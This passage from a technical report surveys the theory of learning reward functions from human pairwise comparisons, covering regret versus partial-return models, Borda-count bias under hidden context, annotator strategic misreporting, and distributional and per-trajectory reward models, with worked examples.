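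In theory, noisy answers separate the two cases. With β = 1, the annotator would choose the safe clip over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if winning earns 11, and once in 8,100 if it earns 9. A learner with a realistic number of labels would probably see no such mistakes. Knox and colleagues also simulated ten small grid tasks, with 3,000 comparisons for each. When a gamble could win 1,000 or lose 50, the partial-return model found a near-optimal policy in none of the ten, with or without noise in the answers. When it could win 100 or lose 1,000, the model failed in all ten without noise and succeeded in all ten with it. The regret model, tested on answers based on regret, succeeded every time.

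The other counterexample is deterministic. An agent can leave a room in one step for a reward of −4, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −1, but worse if each has a reward of −3. In both cases, an error-free annotator who compares single steps prefers either step of the detour to the direct exit.

How much the order reveals depends on the task. Skalse and colleagues proved that error-free comparisons of all segments sometimes determine the reward up to its scale. For example, they do if one action is worth exactly as much as doing another action twice, because the tie fixes the ratio of their rewards. In other tasks, the order fixes only the ranking of single-step rewards and which of them are 0. The missing information can also be recovered by asking the annotator to compare lotteries, such as an even chance of two trajectories against a third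 trajectory for certain. Error-free answers to all such questions determine the reward except for its scale, the same limited potential shaping as before, and changes on unreachable transitions.

### What regret comparisons determine

Knox and colleagues call a model of preferences identifiable if every reward function that best fits unlimited data has the same set of optimal policies as the true one. This requires less than recovering the reward function itself. They proved that the regret model, in which annotators judge segments by regret, is identifiable in every task, even if the learner does not know the discount factor. The result holds for any fixed segment length, provided the data contain every possible pair of segments of that length, each compared infinitely many times.

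With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward must predict every answer's true probability, so it ranks all segments by regret in the same order as the true reward does. Regret is never negative, and it is 0 only when every action in the segment is optimal. The segments with the least regret therefore show which actions are optimal in each state, which determines the optimal policies. The argument requires that the annotator prefer the segment with less regret more than half the time and be indifferent when the regrets are equal. The exact form of the noise doesn't matter, and the answers can also be noise-free.

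This also removes the problem with the constant. In the vase example, subtracting 0.5 from every step would make the shortcut optimal, and an annotator who judged by regret would then prefer clips of the robot taking it. The answers would change, so the learner could rule the constant out. The unknown discount factor is a problem for partial return but not for regret. A one-step clip has the same partial return whatever the discount factor, so the learner cannot tell from comparisons of such clips how much the annotator cares about the future.

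However, the theorem assumes that annotators already know, at least implicitly, which actions are optimal everywhere, and shows only that the learner can recover this knowledge from their answers. It gives no guarantee for tasks in which annotators recognise a good result but don't know the best way to reach it.

### When the environment changes

A reward that yields the right policy in one environment may fail in another, and partial return has the advantage for learning a reward that works in both. Regret depends on an action's average reward over its possible outcomes, so regret-based comparisons cannot show how the reward is divided among those outcomes.

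In the two-door example, the robot receives a reward of −1 for each attempt to go up or down, whether or not it slips. Suppose the learner instead settles on a reward of +1 for an attempt that works and −19 for a slip. Attempts work nine times in ten, so the average is still 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1, and every regret and the optimal policy stay the same. If the floor then gets wetter and attempts work only half the time, the robot should still keep trying under the true reward, but the learned reward for an attempt now averages −9, which makes waiting at the start for all ten steps the best policy. An annotator who judged by partial return would have exposed the error by rating a clip of a slip as equal to a clip of waiting.

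Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen with any data computable from Q\*, including comparisons based on regret. If an action's transition probabilities change, then for any chosen number, some reward fits the old data and gives that action that average value in the new environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved related results for learning from observed behaviour instead of comparisons. In that setting, even a tiny change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor removes every guarantee.

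These are worst cases. A learner that favours small or simple rewards might never arrive at −19 for a slip, although the data do not rule it out. A reward that depends only on the state and the action cannot be split between outcomes in this way, but another problem remains. The old optimal advantages also fit every regret-based answer, and they depend on the old transition probabilities. If only the way to the top door gets wetter, the robot should go down. But the old advantages are 0 for both directions, so a robot trained on them would have no reason to prefer the bottom door.

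Noisy partial-return comparisons of segments of all lengths avoid the problem because they determine the reward of each outcome separately. The learned reward then carries over to any environment whose transitions were all possible in the old one. Comparisons of whole trajectories leave some potential shaping undetermined, which is harmless when only the transition probabilities change but can do harm if the discount factor changes. The shaped corridor reward adds 2 in the first half and subtracts 2 in the second. With γ = 0.5, the subtraction counts for only 1, so walking the whole corridor appears to have a return of −0.5 when its true return is −1.5. If the robot could also give up at the start for a return of −1, it should do so, but under the shaped reward it would walk.

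### Scale and noise

The formula for recovering a reward from an empty clip contains the noise parameter β. Comparisons can identify only the product of β and the reward, so an annotator who cares a great deal but answers carelessly looks the same as one who cares less and answers carefully.

For a single annotator, a wrong guess about β rarely matters, because it multiplies all rewards by the same positive number and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate similarly proved that when learning from the behaviour of people who choose better actions more often, assuming the wrong noise level still leads to the correct ranking of all policies. The scale matters when training adds another term to the reward, such as a bonus for randomness or a penalty for moving away from an earlier policy, because doubling the reward halves that term's relative weight.

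Mistaking the form of the noise is more serious than mistaking its level. Suppose that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time and the learner, unaware of this, applies the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1. The learner then estimates a true difference of 2 as 1.7 and a true difference of 10 as 2.9. Rescaling cannot correct this, because large differences shrink much more than small ones, and the learner may misjudge a gamble that depends on a large difference.

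With several annotators, the learner also needs to know how their scales compare. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies experts who share one reward function but differ in reliability, and it represents each expert's reliability with a separate "trust" parameter. Here too, the answers depend only on the product of an expert's trust parameter and the difference in return. But when two experts judge the same pair of trajectories, the learner can infer how reliable one is relative to the other, only because their shared reward function makes the difference in return the same for both.

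## Hidden context and what pooled comparisons learn

Pooled labels from experts who share one reward function still point to that function, even if the experts differ in reliability. But if annotators want different things, the pooled labels can produce a reward that matches nobody's wishes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the standard fit learns in that case. Their theorems cover one-step choices, where every item can have its own score, and only partly carry over to trajectories.

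### A definition

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the utility of an item as u(a, z), where a is everything the learner can see, such as a chatbot's answer, and z is the hidden context. Each comparison has its own z, drawn at random from a distribution D. The annotator picks the item with the higher utility under that z, or picks at random if the two are equal. With unlimited data, the learner finds out how often annotators prefer a to b, averaged over z:

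$$p(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[O(a,b,z)], \qquad O(a,b,z) = \begin{cases} 1 & u(a,z) > u(b,z) \\ 1/2 & u(a,z) = u(b,z) \\ 0 & u(a,z) < u(b,z). \end{cases}$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues name four sources of hidden context. Annotators may use facts the learner never sees, such as the day of the week. A developer may merge labels that annotators gave with different objectives in mind. Annotators may have different values. Finally, people make errors and behave irrationally. The formula has no separate noise term because z can include these lapses. An annotator's unrecorded choice between judging by partial return and judging by regret also fits the definition of hidden context.

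### Ranking by Borda count

The Borda count of an item is the average probability that annotators prefer it to the other items:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|-1} \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b),$$

where |A| is the number of items. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit ranks items exactly by their Borda counts. "Unrestricted" means that the fit can give each item any score, whatever the scores of the others. The theorem also assumes unlimited data in which all pairs are equally common.

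The proof looks at the point where the fit stops improving. There, each item's fitted score û(a) satisfies

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b))}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for the item if it meets every other item once, and the right side is the number it actually gets on average. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the items that win more must have higher scores. This argument holds even if people don't answer as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who used it for data that did follow the model.

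Direct preference optimisation, a popular way to train a chatbot on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, has the same problem. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), it also follows the Borda count.

### Borda count and average utility

A model fitted to pooled labels can score one item below another that has lower average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention a grant for low-income families. 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility when it mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant therefore raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But only 20% of the answers favour mentioning it, so its fitted score relative to leaving it out is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and the trained chatbot doesn't mention the grant. The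 result would be the same if each low-income student gained 1,000 units.

Noise in the answers helps a little, because people make fewer mistakes about things that matter a lot to them. If each user answered according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, high-income users would choose the grant 27% of the time and low-income users almost always. The grant's share of all answers would rise to 42%, which is still a minority.

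Borda count treats strong preferences this way because it replaces each person's utility for an item with the item's rank among that person's options. Once an item is someone's favourite, making it even better for them doesn't change its rank. This is not always a defect, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out.

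They also proved that the fit ranks items by average utility if each item's deviation from its average utility under a particular z is independent of the other items' deviations and has the same distribution, and if two items' deviations can differ by small amounts. Ordinary random error can meet these conditions, but disagreement about values usually doesn't, because people disagree about some items much more than others. In the college example, nearly all the disagreement is about the grant.

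Majorities outvoting minorities is only part of the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case in which the majority favours the item with the higher average utility in every pair, and the fit still gets the ranking wrong. The table applies their numbers to the two-door robot on a dry floor where it never slips, giving the utility of each course of action relative to waiting at the start.

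| | Top door | Bottom door | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators | +8 | +1 | 0 |
| 30% of annotators | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| 10% of annotators | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Borda count | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The top door beats the bottom door in 60% of comparisons and beats waiting in 60%. The bottom door loses to the top door but beats waiting in 90% of comparisons, so it ranks first.

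Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context. Suppose item a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, item b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In another, b is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. In both populations, half the people prefer a and half prefer b, so any method must give the same ranking for both, and that ranking will be wrong for one of them.

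Halpern and colleagues note that the difficulty remains when people answer with Bradley-Terry noise. If 80% of people lose 0.51 from an item and 20% gain 10, the answers split evenly, as they would if nobody cared, even though the average gain is about 1.6. Anonymous comparisons cannot distinguish these two populations, though several answers from the same person could help.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much average utility can be lost in the worst case for one-step choices, with utilities between 0 and 1 and noise parameter β. For large β, the standard method may achieve only about 1/β of the best possible average utility, or less. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 2/β of the best possible average. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a policy whose outputs win at least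 half of their comparisons against those of any other policy, rather than fitting a reward.

### Sums of per-step rewards

In a Markov decision process, a segment's fitted score is a sum of per-step rewards, so segments that share steps also share part of their scores. The exact Borda theorem no longer applies. The derivation below, made for this report and not a published theorem, adapts the condition that Halpern and colleagues use to prove the Borda result.

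Let n_σ(s, a) be the number of times that segment σ takes action a in state s. With γ = 1, the fitted score of the segment is

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{s,a} n_\sigma(s,a)\,\hat r(s,a).$$

For a pair of segments σ₁ and σ₂, let p be the share of annotators who prefer σ₁ and p̂ the share that the model predicts. Raising r̂(s, a) slightly changes the gap between the two scores in proportion to the difference in visit counts. At the best fit, no such change can improve the likelihood, so for every state and action

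$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p - \hat p)\,\big(n_{\sigma_1}(s,a) - n_{\sigma_2}(s,a)\big)\right] = 0,$$

where the average runs over the pairs in the data. Writing σ⁺ for the preferred segment and σ⁻ for the rejected one, this is the same as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[n_{\sigma^+}(s,a) - n_{\sigma^-}(s,a)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[n_{\sigma^+}(s,a) - n_{\sigma^-}(s,a)\right].$$

The pooled fit therefore matches how much more often each step appears in preferred segments than in rejected ones. If every segment had its own adjustable score, the fit would, by the same argument, match each segment's number of wins, which gives the Borda theorem again. When segments share steps, the fit can predict the wrong number of wins for individual segments, as long as the errors cancel for every step. A neural network has even less freedom because it also shares parameters between states.

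The three courses of action in the robot table have no steps in common, so their scores can vary freely and the Borda ranking is still exact. Shared steps can cause a worse mistake. Suppose that a cleaning robot can vacuum, mop or idle at each step. For 60% of annotators, mopping is worth 2, vacuuming 1 and idling 0. The other 40% hate the noise, so vacuuming is worth −1 to them, and mopping and idling are worth 0. Everyone prefers mopping to vacuuming. The learner has error-free comparisons of three clips:

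| Clip | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum, vacuum, mop | 4 | −2 |
| Vacuum, mop, idle | 3 | −1 |
| Idle, idle, idle | 0 | 0 |

The two groups rank the clips in opposite orders, so the majority's choice wins every pair by 60 to 40. In fifteen comparisons, five of each pair, the preferred clips contain four more vacuuming steps and two more mopping steps in total than the rejected clips. With idling fixed at 0, the fitted rewards that reproduce these counts are 0.27 for vacuuming and 0 for mopping. A robot trained on these rewards vacuums all the time, although every annotator would prefer that it mop.

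The fit goes wrong because the pooled answers don't show that the majority cares much more about the mopping than about the extra vacuuming. If both groups answered with Bradley-Terry noise, the fitted rewards would be in the right order, at about 0.07 for vacuuming and 0.55 for mopping. Adding about three direct comparisons between mopping and vacuuming for every hundred comparisons of each of the other pairs would also correct the fit.

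Collecting more pairs is not always enough, because the Bradley-Terry fit can reverse a unanimous preference even when every annotator has compared every pair. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, a form that includes sums over visit counts. Their proof constructs sets of items and annotators for which the reversal happens, but it doesn't show how common such reversals are. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm for the same kind of reward that violates unanimity less often than the standard fit.

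*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) found a milder pattern in simulated control tasks. The annotators agreed on which states were unsafe but disagreed about the goal, such as whether a simulated runner should stand still or run fast, and one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. The pooled reward ranked safe trajectories above unsafe ones, but it overrated the behaviour that the majority wanted. Lin and Brown also proved that a pooled reward preserves unanimous preferences for safety, and that it follows one group's ranking completely once that group's share is large enough. Both proofs apply the Borda theorem to whole trajectories, as if each trajectory's score could be set independently, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorems for rewards that are sums over steps.

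### The policy chooses the competition

An item's Borda count depends on which items it is compared with. Halpern and colleagues state a more general version of the theorem, in which the two items in each pair are drawn independently from some distribution. The fit then ranks an item by how often it beats a random draw from that distribution. When an agent learns from its own trajectories, the current policy determines the distribution.

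In the robot table, the top door does 0.1 better than the bottom door against clips of either door, counting a clip's comparison with its own kind as a tie, and 0.3 worse against clips of waiting. The top door therefore ranks first when waiting makes up less than a quarter of the clips, and the bottom door ranks first when waiting makes up more. An untrained policy that waits a lot would produce data that favour the bottom door. As the policy improves and waits less, fresh data would favour the top door, even though the annotators' preferences have not changed.

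The same happens, though less neatly, when scores are sums over steps. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) showed that when the Bradley-Terry model does not hold, the fit finds the closest approximation to people's true choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. When the model holds, these weights don't affect the answer with unlimited data, as long as the comparisons cover enough pairs. Hidden context makes the weights matter because the fit then has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others.

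Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues describe how adding many paraphrases of one chatbot answer can change the scores of unrelated answers. They also describe a remedy that gives less weight to items in crowded regions. A policy that produces hundreds of nearly identical clips creates the same problem, but applying the remedy there requires a measure of how similar two clips are.

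### The incentive to misreport

Under Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by lying. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the top door, then the bottom door, then waiting, and the other 40% prefer the bottom door, then the top, then waiting. With honest answers, the top door has a Borda count of 0.8 and the bottom door 0.7. If the minority claim that they would rather the robot wait than use the top door, the top door falls to 0.6 and the bottom door wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this well-known weakness of the voting rule applies to reward learning too.

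Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators who compare whole trajectories can gain by lying under two methods designed for annotators with different rewards. Under one of these methods, a single dishonest annotator can in the worst case make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including that annotator, cares about.

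Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k annotators, a method that completely removes the incentive to lie may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average return. The proof uses a classic theorem that any voting rule immune to lying either follows one fixed voter or chooses between two fixed options. Their own method fits a separate reward to each annotator's labels and takes a median. Under further assumptions, it leaves only a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each annotator gives more labels. The method needs linked comparisons, which show which labels came from the same person.

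### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, a way to detect hidden context. The model learns a distribution of scores for each item instead of a single score. The distribution is meant to show how the item's utility varies with z. They tested the method only on one-step choices.

One variant gives each item a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). If an annotator prefers a to b, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a random score for a exceeds a random score for b:

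$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other variant is categorical. It fixes n evenly spaced scores, ten in the experiments, and learns a probability pᵢ(a) for each. Its loss is

$$-\log\left[\sum_{i > j} p_i(a)\,p_j(b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i(a)\,p_i(b)\right].$$

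To measure how much hidden context affects a dataset, the team adapted the r² statistic from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(a)]},$$

where μ(a) and Var(a) are the mean and variance of the item's score distribution. A value of 1 means that the visible features explain all the variation in scores, and lower values mean that more of it comes from hidden context.

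The team first tried the method on artificial data. Each item was a number between 0 and 1. Up to 0.8, an item's utility equalled its number. Above 0.8, the utility was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so the average utility still equalled the number. The standard fit gave its highest scores to items just below 0.8 and much lower scores to items above it, as the Borda count predicts. The distributional models correctly showed a wide spread of scores above 0.8.

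The main experiment used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators had judged some pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A model could often predict the objective from the prompt, so the team used the language model GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained one safe answer and one harmful one.

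| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

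The "cautious" versions rate an answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the mean. A harmful but helpful answer tends to have a wide distribution, because it scores well on one objective and badly on the other, so its 1st percentile is low. When the distributional models used the mean, they did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model, so the improvement came from using the 1st percentile. The team tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

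The r² measure also detected the mixture. For the mean-and-variance model, it was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. For the categorical model, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 was the value for mixed labels in the first model and for harmlessness labels alone in the second, r² is useful for comparing datasets with the same model but has no universal threshold. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) described detection as the method's main use, with a wide distribution being a sign that developers should look more closely at their data.

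Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons cannot fix the scale of the mean-and-variance model, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged. The size of a standard deviation is therefore meaningless on its own, although r² and the cautious ranking are unaffected. They set the scale with extra labels marking whether each answer is above a low and a high quality threshold. The normal distribution may also have the wrong shape, since *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators' disagreements often form separate clusters, which a single bell curve cannot represent.

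Both variants also treat the scores of the two items as independent, although the same annotator, with the same z, judges both. This simplification causes larger errors for trajectories. Someone who dislikes noise dislikes it at every step, so adding up a separate distribution for each state gives the wrong spread for the trajectory's total score.

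## Hidden context that stays fixed through a trajectory

Separate distributions for each state can represent that people disagree about vacuuming and about drilling, but not that the same people object to both. Whether this omission matters depends on how long the hidden context lasts and how the scores are used.

### How long hidden context lasts

A lapse of attention affects only one comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues represent such errors by adding new random noise to each item's utility every time someone makes a comparison. Some models also treat longer-lasting context separately for each comparison. *MiCRo* (2025), a method for personalising chatbots, assumes that people belong to several subpopulations, but it assigns a subpopulation to each comparison rather than to each person.

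An annotator's tastes stay the same across all their answers. Boldi, Ding and colleagues call this persistent annotator identity in *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024). One answer can help predict another, because the people who prefer clip A to clip B may also be the ones who prefer B to C. Variational preference learning, an earlier method described in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), gives each annotator a single hidden variable to capture such links.

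Context can also last for one episode. *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks in which a reward function is drawn at random at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end, as when a website serves a different visitor each time. The agent receives numerical rewards, not comparisons. If a person gets tired or changes their mind partway through, the context changes within the episode, and the learner needs another kind of model.

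*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a navigation task that shows why it matters how long a hidden context lasts. A simulated demonstrator goes left or right at two places. In one version, a separate hidden context governs each choice, and all four combinations occur. In the other, one context governs both choices, and only left-left and right-right occur. If left and right are equally common, neither place alone distinguishes the two versions. A model that treats the places separately would predict that a quarter of all paths go left and then right, but none do when one context governs both choices.

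### Three states and two groups

Boldi and colleagues make the same point about rewards with three states, A, B and C. Suppose that two equally large groups value them as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A set of whole reward functions stores the rows of this table, while a model with a distribution for each state stores the columns. All three columns have the same distribution, since every state is worth 1 to half the people and 0 to the other half.

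Now suppose that the agent visits two states:

| Path | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Variance | Variance from columns alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| BC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The columns alone don't show how the values of different states are related, so it is natural to assume they are independent. Each path's total would then be 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, like the number of heads in two tosses of a fair coin. These probabilities are wrong for all three paths, since AB gives group 2 a total of 0, while BC and AC give everybody exactly 1.

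The example favors the per-state model by assuming that the model has already learned the right distribution for each state. If annotators from both groups compared single states, A and B would tie for everyone, and the groups would split evenly over the other two pairs. Each state in every pair would then be preferred 50% of the time, just as if every annotator were indifferent between the states.

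### The missing covariance

Let r(s, z) be the reward that a person with hidden context z assigns to state s. For a fixed path, the variance of the total across people is

$$\mathrm{Var}_z\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,z)\Big] = \sum_t \mathrm{Var}_z[r(s_t,z)] + 2\sum_{t<u} \mathrm{Cov}_z[r(s_t,z),\, r(s_u,z)].$$

The columns determine the first sum but not the second. In the example, each state has a variance of 1/4. Half the people value both A and B at 1, so the average of their product is 1/2 and their covariance is 1/2 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. No one values both B and C at 1, so their covariance is 0 − 1/4 = −1/4. The variance is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 + 2/4 = 1 for AB and 1/4 + 1/4 − 2/4 = 0 for BC.

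The per-state model gets the spread wrong only when a trajectory has several steps and the context lasts across them. If there is only one step, the second sum is empty, so a distribution for each item gives the right spread. If there are many steps but the context is new at each one, every covariance is 0 and the per-state model is again right.

The error from treating steps as independent grows with the length of the episode. Suppose a robot vacuums for 100 steps, and each step has a value of 1 for 60% of people and −1 for the 40% who hate the noise. The total is 100 for the first group and −100 for the second, so the standard deviation across people is 98. A model that treats the steps as independent gets the average of 20 right but puts the standard deviation at about 10. It therefore estimates a 2% chance that a person would have been better off without the vacuuming, when the true figure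 is 40%.

### The case for whole reward functions

Current methods divide along this line. As Fang and colleagues describe, some learn a reward function for each person or group, and others learn a distribution of scores for each item. Boldi and colleagues argue that tasks with many steps need whole reward functions. Their argument rests on four premises, the last of which they leave mostly implicit:

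1. A person's hidden context stays the same throughout a trajectory.
2. A trajectory is worth the sum of that person's rewards for its steps.
3. A distribution for each state does not record which values belong to the same person.
4. The learner's goal depends on how the totals differ between people.

If all four hold, the learner needs to represent how one person's rewards at different states are related. A list of reward functions, with the share of people who hold each, is enough.

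For two equally large groups, the averages and covariances are also enough, because they determine both reward functions. Kwon and colleagues showed this in 2021 for numerical rewards. Let d(s) be half the difference between the two groups' rewards at state s. The covariance between the rewards at two states is the product of their values of d. In the three-state example, these products give d = 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, or the same numbers with all signs reversed. Adding d to the average rewards, which are all 1/2, gives 1, 1, 0, and subtracting it gives 0, 0, 1. These are the two rows of the table, and reversing the signs only swaps the order of the groups.

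With more types, covariances can miss dependence among three or more states. Suppose four equally common types value three states at (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Every pair of states has a covariance of 0, as if the values were independent. But a path through all three states is worth nothing to a quarter of the people, when it would be worth nothing to only an eighth if the values were independent. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses averages of products of up to 2M − 1 rewards when there are M types, again with numerical rewards.

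The experiments by Boldi and colleagues support the argument only indirectly. In a simulated task with two doors, one group of annotators preferred the top door and the other preferred the bottom door. The team's method, which looks for policies that satisfy different compatible subsets of the preferences, found good policies for both groups, while a set of policies trained by contrastive preference learning served only one. However, the contrastive baseline did not use per-state distributions. The robot also passes through only one door on its way to the goal, so there was probably little covariance between steps to lose. A task with several disputed steps, like the one with two left-or-right choices, would be a better test.

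### Scoring whole trajectories instead

One reply to the argument is to keep the distributions but attach them to complete trajectories. AB would then score 2 or 0, and BC would score exactly 1. Each total already includes the covariance, so the model describes both paths correctly.

But a score for a whole trajectory doesn't tell the learner which steps earned it, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms train on a reward for each step. When there is a single reward function, this makes learning harder but not impossible. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that a learner can convert recorded total returns into per-step rewards. If the data cover the relevant states and actions well enough, the loss in accuracy grows only polynomially with episode length. The result extends to Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectories. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025)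 gives an algorithm that explores using only a reward at the end of each episode, but also identifies a fundamental gap between this kind of feedback and per-step feedback. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* finds that learning is harder even in a deterministic task with two actions, because the learner sees a single number in place of many rewards.

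A more serious difficulty with several types is that suitable per-step rewards may not exist. Suppose the agent can also stay where it is for a second step, and the learner scores each path by its value to the worse-off group. AA and CC both score 0, so the per-step rewards for A and C would both have to be 0, but then AC would also score 0 instead of its actual score of 1.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this kind of score by adding a running total for each objective to the state. After a visit to A, the totals are 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2. Going to C next raises the lower total and going to B does not, so the agent can again receive an ordinary reward at each step. But tracking these totals requires a separate reward function for each group, which a distribution of trajectory scores does not provide.

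The link between a group's scores is lost across trajectories as well as across steps. AB is worth 2 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, and CC is the reverse, so both trajectories have the same distribution of scores. An agent that always takes AB gives group 2 nothing, while an agent that takes AB half the time and CC the other half gives each group an average of 1. Both agents still produce the same distribution of trajectory scores.

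### When the average is enough

It is also possible to reject the premise that the goal depends on differences between people. If the learner wants the highest average return, the covariances drop out, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,z)\Big] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_z[r(s_t,z)].$$

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) relies on the same fact to plan under uncertainty about one person's reward function. A planner that maximizes only expected return can replace the possible reward functions with their mean. In the three-state example, every path has an average of 1, so all paths are equally good by this criterion. The learner still has to estimate the average rewards, and the standard fit to pooled comparisons often gets them wrong.

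This reply works for a policy that behaves the same way for every user, but not for a history-dependent policy, which can react to what has happened so far in the episode. Suppose the agent visits A first and sees the reward. If the reward is 1, it goes to B for a total of 2. If the reward is 0, it goes to C for a total of 1. The average is 1.5, better than any fixed path in the table. But the agent can plan this only if it knows that people who value A also value B, which the columns leave out. Kwon and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that average rewards are not enough to find the best policy of this kind. An agent trained on comparisons can use such a policy only if it gets some feedback from its current user during the episode.

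### Fairness, risk aversion and personalisation

Some goals, including fairness under some definitions, require whole reward functions even if the agent learns nothing about its user along the way. *FairDICE* (2025) computes a separate return for each reward function and then combines them. A weighted sum reduces the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning with one averaged reward, but a strictly concave combination, in which an extra unit counts for less the more a group already has, does not. With the sum of square roots, for example, AB scores √2 + 0 ≈ 1.41 and BC scores 1 + 1 = 2, although their averages are equal.

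Risk aversion has the same effect. The method of Brown and colleagues balances the expected return against the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over a chosen share of the worst cases. It samples complete reward functions (2,000 in the experiments) and computes a policy's return under each. In one experiment, the agent maintained a machine whose repair and neglect costs were uncertain. The policy with the best expected return never replaced any parts. The most cautious policy, optimized only for the worst 1% of cases, sometimes replaced them in the middle two of the four states and always in the last. The uncertainty here came from a prior over costs, not from disagreement between annotators, but the calculation is the same for a population of user types.

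Applying caution to each state separately can go wrong because a trajectory's worst value can be higher than the sum of its states' worst values, whereas averages simply add. In the example, each state's worst value is 0, so adding worst values gives 0 for both AB and BC, even though BC guarantees everyone 1.

Personalisation depends most directly on the rows. Someone in group 1 should get AB and someone in group 2 should get a path that includes C, but identical columns give no reason to treat them differently. Lasting context therefore matters for personalisation even in one-step choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons between chatbot answers, which can work only if the person's tastes persist across comparisons. Boldi and colleagues say that a separate distribution for each answer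 is adequate in one-step settings, which is true for judging how risky an answer is but not for choosing an answer to suit a particular person.

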